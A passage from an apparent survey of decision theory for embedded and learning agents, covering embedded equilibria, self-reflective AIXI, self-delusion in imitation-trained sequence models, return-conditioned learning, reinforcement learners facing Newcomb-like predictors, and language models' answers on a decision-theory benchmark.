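Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium in this game, because each player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", which drops the requirement that the other policy stays fixed. Each agent must have the policy that is best by its own conditional expectations, and its beliefs must give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

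If an agent is certain that it will cooperate, its expectations conditional on defecting are undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues define them as limits. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, the probability that the other player defects, given that the agent does, is 1. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

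The result depends on which outcome gets the small probability ε. If the agent instead assigns it to the outcome in which it defects and the other cooperates, defecting is worth 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In the limit, both sets of beliefs agree on everything that happens when the players cooperate, so the agent can't learn from experience of cooperation which is right.

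A stricter concept, the "embedded equilibrium", removes some of this freedom by requiring all the agents to use the same distribution to work out what would follow from acts that nobody takes. Nature or a designer supplies this distribution, for example by creating the agents as copies. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the copies always choose the same act under that distribution.

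The main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which every agent sees all acts and knows its own payoffs. The theorem assumes that each agent chooses the best policy by its own conditional expectations, and that its prior gives every history a positive probability and contains a grain of truth about the universe, including its own policy. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs about the future may be wrong by up to ε. If the agents also share the same mixture of hypotheses, they behave almost as they would in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

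The theorem is much less informative about environments in which agents have private information or must learn what rewards they will get. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in these environments any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any departure from its routine would be a disaster, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong. The corresponding concept for agents with separate beliefs has the same defect. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore does not ensure that the agents behave well, unless they also explore.

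The grain-of-truth condition requires a class of universes that contains the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtain one by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor.

### The case for conditioning on the next act

Wyeth combines joint prediction with a reflective oracle in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. The agent conditions on its next act and predicts its later ones, without assuming that it will carry out a plan. He sees an advantage in its ability to learn about the world from its own acts, which should matter in games against copies of itself.

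An agent that predicts its own acts can also allow for losing control of itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its behaviour from what it did in such rooms before, so it can learn to stay out. Wyeth's formal version lets the malfunction depend only on the history of acts and observations, so it doesn't cover hidden damage. In the five-and-ten example, where only a broken agent takes the ten, an accurate prediction could still lead the agent to reject the better act.

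The agent never divides by zero, because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability. This holds even if the agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain what it will do. Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probability of an act becomes very small.

Wyeth argues that it makes little difference whether the agent has one mixture or, like Self-AIXI, two separate ones. With a reflective oracle, each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. He calls the remaining difference an inductive bias, but such a bias can have permanent effects when it influences what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, priors with α = 0.05 and α = 0.2 also differ by no more than a fixed factor, yet the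 copies defect forever under one and learn to cooperate under the other.

The agent's caution about its own future acts can make it pass up a good option, which Wyeth illustrates with a swimmer on an island. She would like to reach another island and could easily swim there, but after jumping in she could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. If she thinks the probability that she would sink is above 1/11, she stays. Because she never jumps, she never learns that she would in fact have swum.

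Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming, roughly, that trying an unusual act doesn't leave Self-AIXI much further from the best attainable reward. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes their conclusion, and Meulemans and colleagues show that the assumption fails for mixtures based on simplicity. Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a theorem that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough about the environment and about its own way of choosing. He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken", because the agent may undervalue acts it doesn't expect to take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

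Meulemans and colleagues avoid the assumption by having their agents plan further ahead as time passes. A swimmer who plans far enough ahead will jump, because she treats swimming as something she can decide to do. Wyeth objects that an agent that treats its later acts as things it can decide to do can't allow for something corrupting them, so the cleaning robot would go back into the radioactive room.

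## Sequence models that act: mistaking one's own output for evidence

No computer can run AIXI or its embedded relatives, but language models already predict acts and observations in a single sequence. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Meulemans and colleagues see a direct analogy with their embedded agents, because a token can record either an agent's act or its observation.

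A predictor of this kind becomes an agent when something carries out its predictions. Suppose the training records show what expert drivers saw and did. The model gives probabilities for the driver's next act, a program draws one act from them, and a car performs it. The program then adds the act and the resulting observation to the sequence, and the model predicts again. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can play chess because it predicts a grandmaster's moves.

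The sequence now contains the model's own acts, which the model treats as if an expert had chosen them. This is a mistake because an expert's act can reveal something the expert knew, while the model's act can't reveal a fact that played no part in producing it.

### A prize in one of two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one holding a prize worth 1 and the other a frog worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The demonstrators know where it is and always open that box. The records include which box they opened and what they found, but not what they knew beforehand.

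A model trained on these records gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random, say box 1. It then conditions on this pick. If T is the box with the prize and A is the box picked, Bayes's rule gives

P(T = 1 | A = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. In fact it finds the prize half of the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Treating the pick as an intervention removes the factor that describes how demonstrators choose, which leaves

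P(T = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5

Box 1 therefore has a conditional expectation of 1 and an interventional expectation of 0, so its selection term is 1. If the demonstrators were right only 90 percent of the time, the model would still assign a probability of 0.9 to finding the prize in whichever box it picked.

Conditioning is harmless if the model can see where the prize is, because the pick then adds no information. It is also correct if someone puts the prize into whichever box the agent picks. The records would look the same in that case, so we can't tell from them whether a model should condition or intervene, as with the umbrella and the rain.

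Ortega and colleagues point out that the standard theories of control and of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, avoid the error without reference to causes. In these theories, an act is an index, not a random variable. It selects one distribution from a family, like the P_a used earlier in place of Savage's variables.

### When failure looks like success

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed slot machine. One arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a probability of 0.2. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the first arm it pulls being the best one.

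| Result of the first pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| The arm doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. Seeing no payout divides those odds by only 3. The conditioning model therefore becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it and getting no payout.

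In one of the three conditioning runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In the second run it settled on another wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. In all three runs with interventions, the model chose the best arm for at least eight of the last ten pulls. Three runs can't establish how often the error occurs, but the odds explain how it can last. Intervening on past acts turns imitation into Thompson sampling, in which the model acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis.

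For a language model, the hidden variable is whatever the writers of its training text knew or intended. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. This could explain some of language models' confident false statements. Ortega and colleagues add that retraining a model on text it has generated would only confirm its mistakes. They expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information, as a long and detailed prompt might.

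### An expert on call

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step the model gives probabilities for what the expert would do, then draws its own act from them. The environment responds to the model's act. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what he would have done in the same position, and the training program penalises the model by

−log P(the expert's act)

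The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's act, not on the act it drew. The model learns to predict observations from what follows its own acts. In the two-box problem, it opens a box at random and finds a frog half the time, so it learns the correct probability of 0.5. With enough training and a flexible enough model, its predictions approach those that treat its past acts as interventions.

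The method requires an expert available during training to advise on situations that the model's own actions create. Recorded demonstrations can't replace this expert. Suppose a recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2. The record doesn't show what box 2 contained. Another record in which an expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place on that occasion. Collecting more records doesn't solve this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open question how to learn from recordings alone, and thought that any answer would need assumptions about the hidden facts.

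Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can manage without an expert if it can act and observe the results. Its own picks are independent of the prize, so half of the records it produces contain a frog. If a fraction m of the training records come from the model and nothing distinguishes them from the experts' records, its probability of finding the prize in the box it picks is

(1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2

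With equal numbers of both kinds of record, this is 0.75. The error disappears if the model trains only on its own records or can tell which records are its own, provided those records include what the environment did. Training on text that the model wrote, with nothing to show whether it was true, would have the opposite effect.

They tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the last five changed at random from game to game. The demonstrators always knew the whole code, so a small model trained on their games learned that a lock opens soon after someone sets the last switches. Retraining the model on its own games reduced a measure of the gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent,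 presumably because retraining can't reveal a random code. The demonstrations were still useful, since a model that learned only from random play succeeded in 0.05 percent of games.

### Asking for a high return

A model that imitates everyone in its records also imitates the incompetent. One remedy is to include the return, the total reward, in each record, so that the model learns the probability of each act given the situation and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return and carries out the act the model predicts. The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network matches it on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks, which suggests that conditioning on the return matters more than the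 network's design.

The method can select bad gambles. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 5 otherwise, so it is worth −3.5 on average. The alternative pays 1 for certain, and the people in the records chose each option half of the time. If the user asks for a return of 10, the model calculates

P(gamble | return of 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

When conditioned on a return of 10, the return-conditioned model gambles every time, because everyone who got 10 had gambled. EDT and CDT would both reject the gamble, since E[X | A = gamble] and E[X | do(gamble)] are both −3.5. Both theories compute the expected payoff of an act, whereas the model predicts an act from a given payoff. In the prize example, a fact that is already settled is hidden from the model. Here the problem arises even if nothing is hidden, because the records of high returns leave out everyone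 who gambled and lost.

Asking for a return of 1 would lead the model to take the safe option, but a sensible target doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case in which one option always pays 1, and a gamble with an average payoff of −2.5 also sometimes pays 1. A model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

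*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where every return is 0 or 1 and no target return leads to the best policy. With illustrative numbers, act a yields 1 with probability 0.9 but people chose it only 10 percent of the time, while act b yields 1 with probability 0.1 and people chose it 90 percent of the time. Each act then accounts for half of the returns of 1, so a model given a target return of 1 chooses each act half of the time. Its average return is 0.5, which is better than the 0.18 in the records but well below the 0.9 it would get by always choosing a.

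### What the records and the environment must be like

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a return-conditioned model will nearly reach its target, assuming unlimited data. The target return must occur with at least some probability α in the records from every starting point. The environment must be almost deterministic, so that each act has its usual result except with a probability of at most ε. And the user must subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. If a task has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the average shortfall from the target is then at most

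ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For example, if ε is 0.001, α is 0.1 and there are ten steps, the model falls short by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps the limit is 120, which is more than the largest possible return, so the formula guarantees nothing. If the environment is deterministic and the target is the best possible return, the model achieves that return.

Even in a deterministic environment, the records may contain too few examples of the target. In one of their problems, every target that favors the better first act occurs in fewer than one record in 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each act from the values of the situations it leads to, avoids this difficulty. It can combine a good beginning from one record with a good ending from another, which return-conditioned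 models generally can't do.

Paster and colleagues observe that these methods are usually tested on nearly deterministic tasks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, which hide the problem of luck. In their analysis, a model can reliably reach a target only if the target carries no information about how chance events will turn out. More precisely, given the past states and acts, learning that the agent reached the target must not change the probability of any state that followed. A return of 10 from the gamble does not meet this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

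### Taking the luck out of the target

Their remedy replaces each record's return with the average for its group. A neural network sorts the records into groups, and its training discourages any grouping that would help a second network predict what the environment does next. In the gambling example, the groups could be the people who gambled and the people who didn't, with averages of −3.5 and 1. A user who asks for an average of 1 gets the safe option. The training objective in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) directly requires that, given the history and the current act, the quantity the model conditions on contain no information about the next reward or the next state.

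In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues raised the best average score from 0.57 with ordinary returns to 0.81 with group averages, compared with 0.70 for a strong method based on estimated values. They warn that the sorting may fail if the environment is too hard to model, and that it depends on training two networks against each other, which can be sensitive to the settings.

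*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a simpler remedy with a weaker result. The method rescales all returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each record a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The model imitates only the successes. In the gambling example, −5 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.4 and 10 becomes 1. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 and the safe option with probability 0.4, so a fifth of the successes are gambles.

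| What the model does | Probability of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates all the records | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Conditions on a return of 10 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Conditions on a success label | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Conditions on a group average of 1 | 0 | 1 |

Russo proves that imitating successes exactly never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the proportional gain in success rate equals the variance of the acts' success rates divided by the square of their mean. The success rates here are 0.1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0225, so the overall success rate rises by 36 percent, from 0.25 to 0.34. The gain is small when the acts have similar success rates. With rates of 0.495 and 0.505, one round of imitation closes only 1 percent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better act.

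Repeating the procedure multiplies the odds of the better act by 0.505/0.495 each time, so the model would need about 230 rounds to choose it 99 percent of the time. This slowness makes it appealing to count only high returns as successes. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably returns about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 and vary widely. Raising the threshold for success at first helps the model find the reliable option. Beyond a certain point, the model selects options that occasionally return more than 0.9, and the average return falls.

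### Expecting to play badly later

A model can also misjudge an act because the people in its records made poor choices after it. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and all other sequences lose. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart.

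A model conditioned on winning copies these proportions, even though after a diamond it would choose diamonds from then on and win every time. It makes the same mistake as Wyeth's swimmer, who stays on her island because she thinks she might choose to sink. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects the mistake.

| Stage | Probability of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
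|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After one retraining | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After two | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After three | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy if the original players tried every act in every situation. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. After two rounds of retraining, the average score of a model that moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The difference between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions conditioned on winning didn't consistently shrink, but the theorem guarantees shrinkage only in the long run.

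### Evidence from language models

The experiments of 2021 to 2024 used simulations and small networks, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Developers now routinely train language models on the models' own output, often by keeping the answers that pass some test and training the model to imitate them. Russo shows that a basic form of reinforcement learning is the special case of this procedure in which the model generates new answers after every update. If such training also reduces the delusion, current models should show it less than models trained by imitation alone.

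The luck that affects return-conditioned agents is also less of a problem in plain text generation. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so a model that imitates successful answers also reproduces how often each intermediate text appeared in them. In environments where the same act can have different results, as Russo explains, the model can copy the successful acts but not the lucky events that accompanied them. A language-model agent that searches the web or negotiates with people is in such an environment.

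Published evidence on whether language-model agents mistake their own acts for evidence is still indirect. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that small models from Google's Gemma 2 family tend to repeat the acts that occur most often in their context. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning cut the share of these frequent acts from 70 to 35 percent when the context contained up to ten repetitions. It also led the models to try more of the available options, but didn't eliminate the bias.

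This resembles the behavior of the simulated model that kept pulling the wrong arm. The cause may be different, because a model could copy a frequent act without drawing any conclusion from it. Another result in the same work suggests false beliefs aren't the whole explanation. The models' reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in those cases they chose the option that looked best among those already tried 58 percent of the time, and the optimal option only 21 percent of the time. A more direct test would present the same guess to a model twice, once as its own and once as an informed expert's, and compare its forecasts of what follows.

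Success at a task wouldn't settle the question either. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually use the predictive model as a starting point for a policy, then train that policy on rewards. A model trained this way could learn to choose well while still wrongly predicting what follows its acts.

### Whose acts the records describe

Meulemans and colleagues seem to contradict the advice to treat acts as interventions. They hold that this treatment is correct when the agent is separate from the system it models, because its act then changes how that system would normally behave. But they call it artificial and harmful when the agent's model includes the agent itself, because it discards evidence about other agents that resemble it.

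The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different training data. In the two-box problem, the records describe informed experts, but the model that takes their place lacks their information. Meulemans and colleagues recommend an intervention for this kind of change. An evidential decision theorist can also say that the deluded model has the wrong conditional probabilities, because it conditions on "an expert picked box 1" when the truth is "someone who doesn't know where the prize is picked box 1". The smoking lesion raised the same question of whether data about other people apply to the agent.

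Once a model has learned from its own interactions, conditioning on its pick gives the correct probability of 0.5. If its records also include games against copies of itself, conditioning preserves the correlation between its acts and theirs, while intervening removes it. EDT and CDT then disagree over a real correlation, and further training on the same interactions would not resolve the disagreement.

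How far this applies to existing models is uncertain. The ideal agents of Meulemans and colleagues update exact probabilities over a single unbroken history, and their hypotheses include the true universe. Existing models learn by small numerical adjustments from batches of separate episodes, and probably can't represent a universe that contains the models themselves. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of their theory would decline gradually or collapse under such approximations.

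## Reward-trained agents and language models facing predictors

A reward-trained agent learns from its own acts, whereas a model that learns by imitation starts from other people's. The simplest reward-trained agent tracks the average reward from each act and mostly repeats the act with the higher average. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem many times. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the other box always holds 1.

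If the predictor foresees the act itself, one-boxing yields a reward of 10 in every round and two-boxing yields 1, so the learner soon takes one box. One-boxing has the higher average reward whenever the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, which is also EDT's threshold for these payoffs.

Suppose the predictor knows only the learner's policy, which is to one-box with probability p. In each round, the predictor draws a sample from that policy and fills the box if the sample is "one box". The learner draws its act separately. On average, one-boxing then yields 10p and two-boxing yields 10p + 1.

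| Probability of one-boxing, p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Two-boxing has a payoff 1 higher than one-boxing in every row, so a learner that keeps shifting towards whichever act currently has the higher payoff will lower p, its probability of one-boxing, until it always takes both boxes. Each shift lowers its average payoff, which is 1 + 9p.

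In both games, the algorithm estimates E[X | A = a], the average payoff in rounds where it did a. When the predictor foresees acts, the contents of the box vary with the act from round to round, so the average includes a selection term and the learner appears to follow EDT. When the predictor knows only the policy and p stays fixed, the act in a given round depends on chance that the predictor can't foresee, as in a randomised trial. The selection term is then zero, and the learner appears to follow CDT. An evidential agent that knew its own p would also take both boxes here. To prefer one-boxing, an agent has to compare different values of p instead of different acts.

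The trial is sound only while p stays fixed. Suppose the learner plays half its rounds at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1, then pools the records. It mostly one-boxed when the box was usually full, so one-boxing averages 8.2 and two-boxing 2.8, although two-boxing paid 1 more within each half. The changing policy is a common cause of the act and the prediction, much as the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. A learner that uses records from many past rounds can therefore look evidential in a game where one that uses only recent rounds looks causal.

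The game a real system would face depends on what the predictor can read. The blogger faabian points out that a predictor with a language model's weights and random seed can foresee its exact output. Without the seed, the predictor faces a random policy.

### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose environment responds to their policy. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), treated Newcomb's problem as a choice between two slot-machine arms, for learners that know nothing about the problem's structure. Bell and colleagues use a more general model. In standard reinforcement learning, the current state and the act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues let these probabilities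 depend on the policy as well.

Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Its makers could run a trial in which the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and might find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But other drivers don't know which style the car is using on a given day of the trial. If the makers then have every car drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front, so the policy does worse than careful driving did in the trial.

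The main theorem concerns value-based learners, which choose acts using estimates of the future reward from each act in each state. It assumes that, in the limit, the learner chooses only acts with the highest estimates, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true values under that policy. Under these conditions, the learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act the policy ever selects is best given the policy. If another act had a higher value under the final policy, its estimate would eventually be higher too, and the learner would change its policy.

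In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so these learners can't converge to one-boxing, although one-boxing earns more. The gap can be much wider in other environments. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, p is the probability of the first of two acts, which pay

First act: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

Second act: −100(p − 1/2)²

The environment penalises any departure from even mixing, but the first act's payoff is always 1 higher than the second's. The best policy is to choose the first act with probability 0.505, which has a value of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy is to choose the first act every time, which has a value of −24.

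The theorem requires accurate estimates even for acts that the learner has stopped choosing, so in practice the learner has to keep trying them. Without that exploration, Bell and colleagues prove only that the acts it still chooses must yield equal rewards. Any policy that always chooses the same act, including one-boxing, meets this weaker requirement. A learner could therefore keep taking one box because it never found out what reward it would get for taking both.

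Sometimes a ratifiable policy is also the best one. In one version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0 and travel itself carries no penalty. Death can predict the probability that the agent chooses each city, but not which city it will choose, so choosing each with probability one half is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. One common type of learner takes the act with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores at random. It can't converge in the Death in Damascus problem, because it always gives one city nearly all the probability.

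A "softmax" learner gives every act some probability, and gives more to acts with higher estimated payoffs. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours those acts, and the designer lowers the temperature over time. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of about 6.7. In many thousands of simulated runs of 5,000 rounds each, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but more runs failed when it fell faster.

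Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is to mix them evenly. A softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would always draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. Mixing the three acts evenly is ratifiable and averages −3. In the simulations, learners that mostly took the act with the highest estimate kept switching between the three acts, and the cycles grew longer.

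A learner that never settles can also do better than one that does. In the Newcomb game where the predictor samples from the policy, suppose a learner remembers every round, usually takes one box and very rarely tries both. Each trial of two-boxing pays about 11. Once these trials have raised the average payoff for two-boxing above 10, the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor now expects this, so the next round pays about 1, the average falls and the learner goes back to one box. About one round pays 1 for every nine trials that pay 11, because (9 × 11 + 1) / 10 = 10. If the learner explores less and less but never stops, the share of rounds in which it takes one box approaches 100 percent, though its policy never converges. A learner that starts out two-boxing keeps two-boxing, because each trial of one-boxing pays about 0.

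Bell and colleagues' own conditions on long-run frequencies permit this outcome, so their theorem does not prove that reward learning always ends in two-boxing. It is still a poor way to get one-boxing, because it depends on the learner using old records to misjudge what two-boxing would pay now. A more direct remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. In the Newcomb game, such a learner would find that its average payoff is 1 + 9p and raise p to 1. Bell and colleagues mention such algorithms but consider their practicality unproven.

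Predictors can also respond to more than the agent's current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that train a copy of the agent on an invented history, such as one in which every reward was zero. The reward can then depend on how the agent would have behaved after experiences it never had.

### How the overseer computes the reward

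In these games the reward is the money in the boxes, but a designer may instead have a person or a program score each act. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer, who scores acts by their expected utility. The overseer can calculate this by conditioning on the act or by treating it as an intervention. The agent can likewise use either EDT or CDT to maximise its score, so the system contains two decision theories, which may conflict.

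The outcome depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual dollar amounts and a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. If the overseer counts the winnings before giving a score, both of her formulas give the same number, because she learns nothing more about the money from the act. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

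Suppose instead that someone invests the winnings out of sight, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who conditions on the act scores one-boxing higher, while one who treats the act as an intervention scores two-boxing 1,000 higher. The score depends only on the act, so an evidential agent and a causal agent both choose whichever act the overseer scores higher.

Oesterheld's proof for the case with visible winnings uses the law of total expectation, which states that the average of one's possible later estimates equals one's present estimate. With R for the score, U for the utility and O for what the overseer observes, an evidential agent facing an evidential overseer expects

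E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a]

A causal agent replaces the outer condition with do(a). Since O already reveals everything about U that the act could reveal, the overseer's formula makes no difference, and the agent maximises E[U | do(a)].

An overseer who believes in CDT and can see only the agent's act has to give scores she believes are inaccurate to train it to take both boxes. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that 900,000 is the best estimate of what it won. But if she gives that as the score, the agent will one-box, which she considers a mistake. Oesterheld adds that a designer who wants the agent to follow the overseer's decision theory should have her score each act before she observes its results, although less accurate scores may slow down learning.

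He assumes the agent already has a model of the world and a fixed decision theory, and he leaves open which theory describes existing reinforcement learning. The repeated Newcomb games suggest there may be no single answer. When the winnings are visible, the same learner takes one box if the predictor foresees its acts, but gradually shifts towards taking two if the predictor samples from its policy. When the winnings are hidden and each act has a fixed score, the learner only has to find out which act scores higher.

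### Choosing a policy by its worst case

An agent that chooses among policies from the start avoids the drift to two-boxing. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world, for example because the world contains the agent. Such an agent averages over the uncertainty it can express in probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, which is called "Knightian" uncertainty.

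Its beliefs are a finite list of evaluators. Each one has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

The value of a policy is the lowest number that any evaluator on the list gives it. The agent calculates this value for a grid of policies, including randomized ones, picks the policy with the highest value and draws an act from it. After an observation, it drops the possibilities that didn't occur but adds their expected payoff to the offset. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the beginning.

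In their Newcomb test the boxes again hold 10 and 1, and the predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α, so a policy is worth

10 · [(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p

The agent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls if α is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing has an expected payoff of 9 and always two-boxing has an expected payoff of 2. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

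Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule doesn't seem to have affected the agent's choice, because everything uncertain in the problem had a probability. The agent took one box because it compared policies, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that compared policies would also have taken one box.

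The worst-case rule did matter in a test without a predictor. The agent had two slot-machine arms, and in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes lost 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1 percent were had a median shortfall from the best policy of about 610. The shortfall was 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an accurate Bayesian agent. These results don't show how an infra-Bayesian agent would learn that it faces a predictor.

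### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), they found that language models with higher scores on the dataset's reasoning tests were more likely to favour one-boxing. One-boxing was also correlated with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

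DTBench, the current version of the dataset, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 are capability questions, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40 percent on them. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box or two, and a model's score on them is the share of its answers that match EDT.

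The capability questions have become easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly. A high score shows that a model can work out what EDT and CDT recommend, but not which theory, if either, describes its own choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model includes a separate decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

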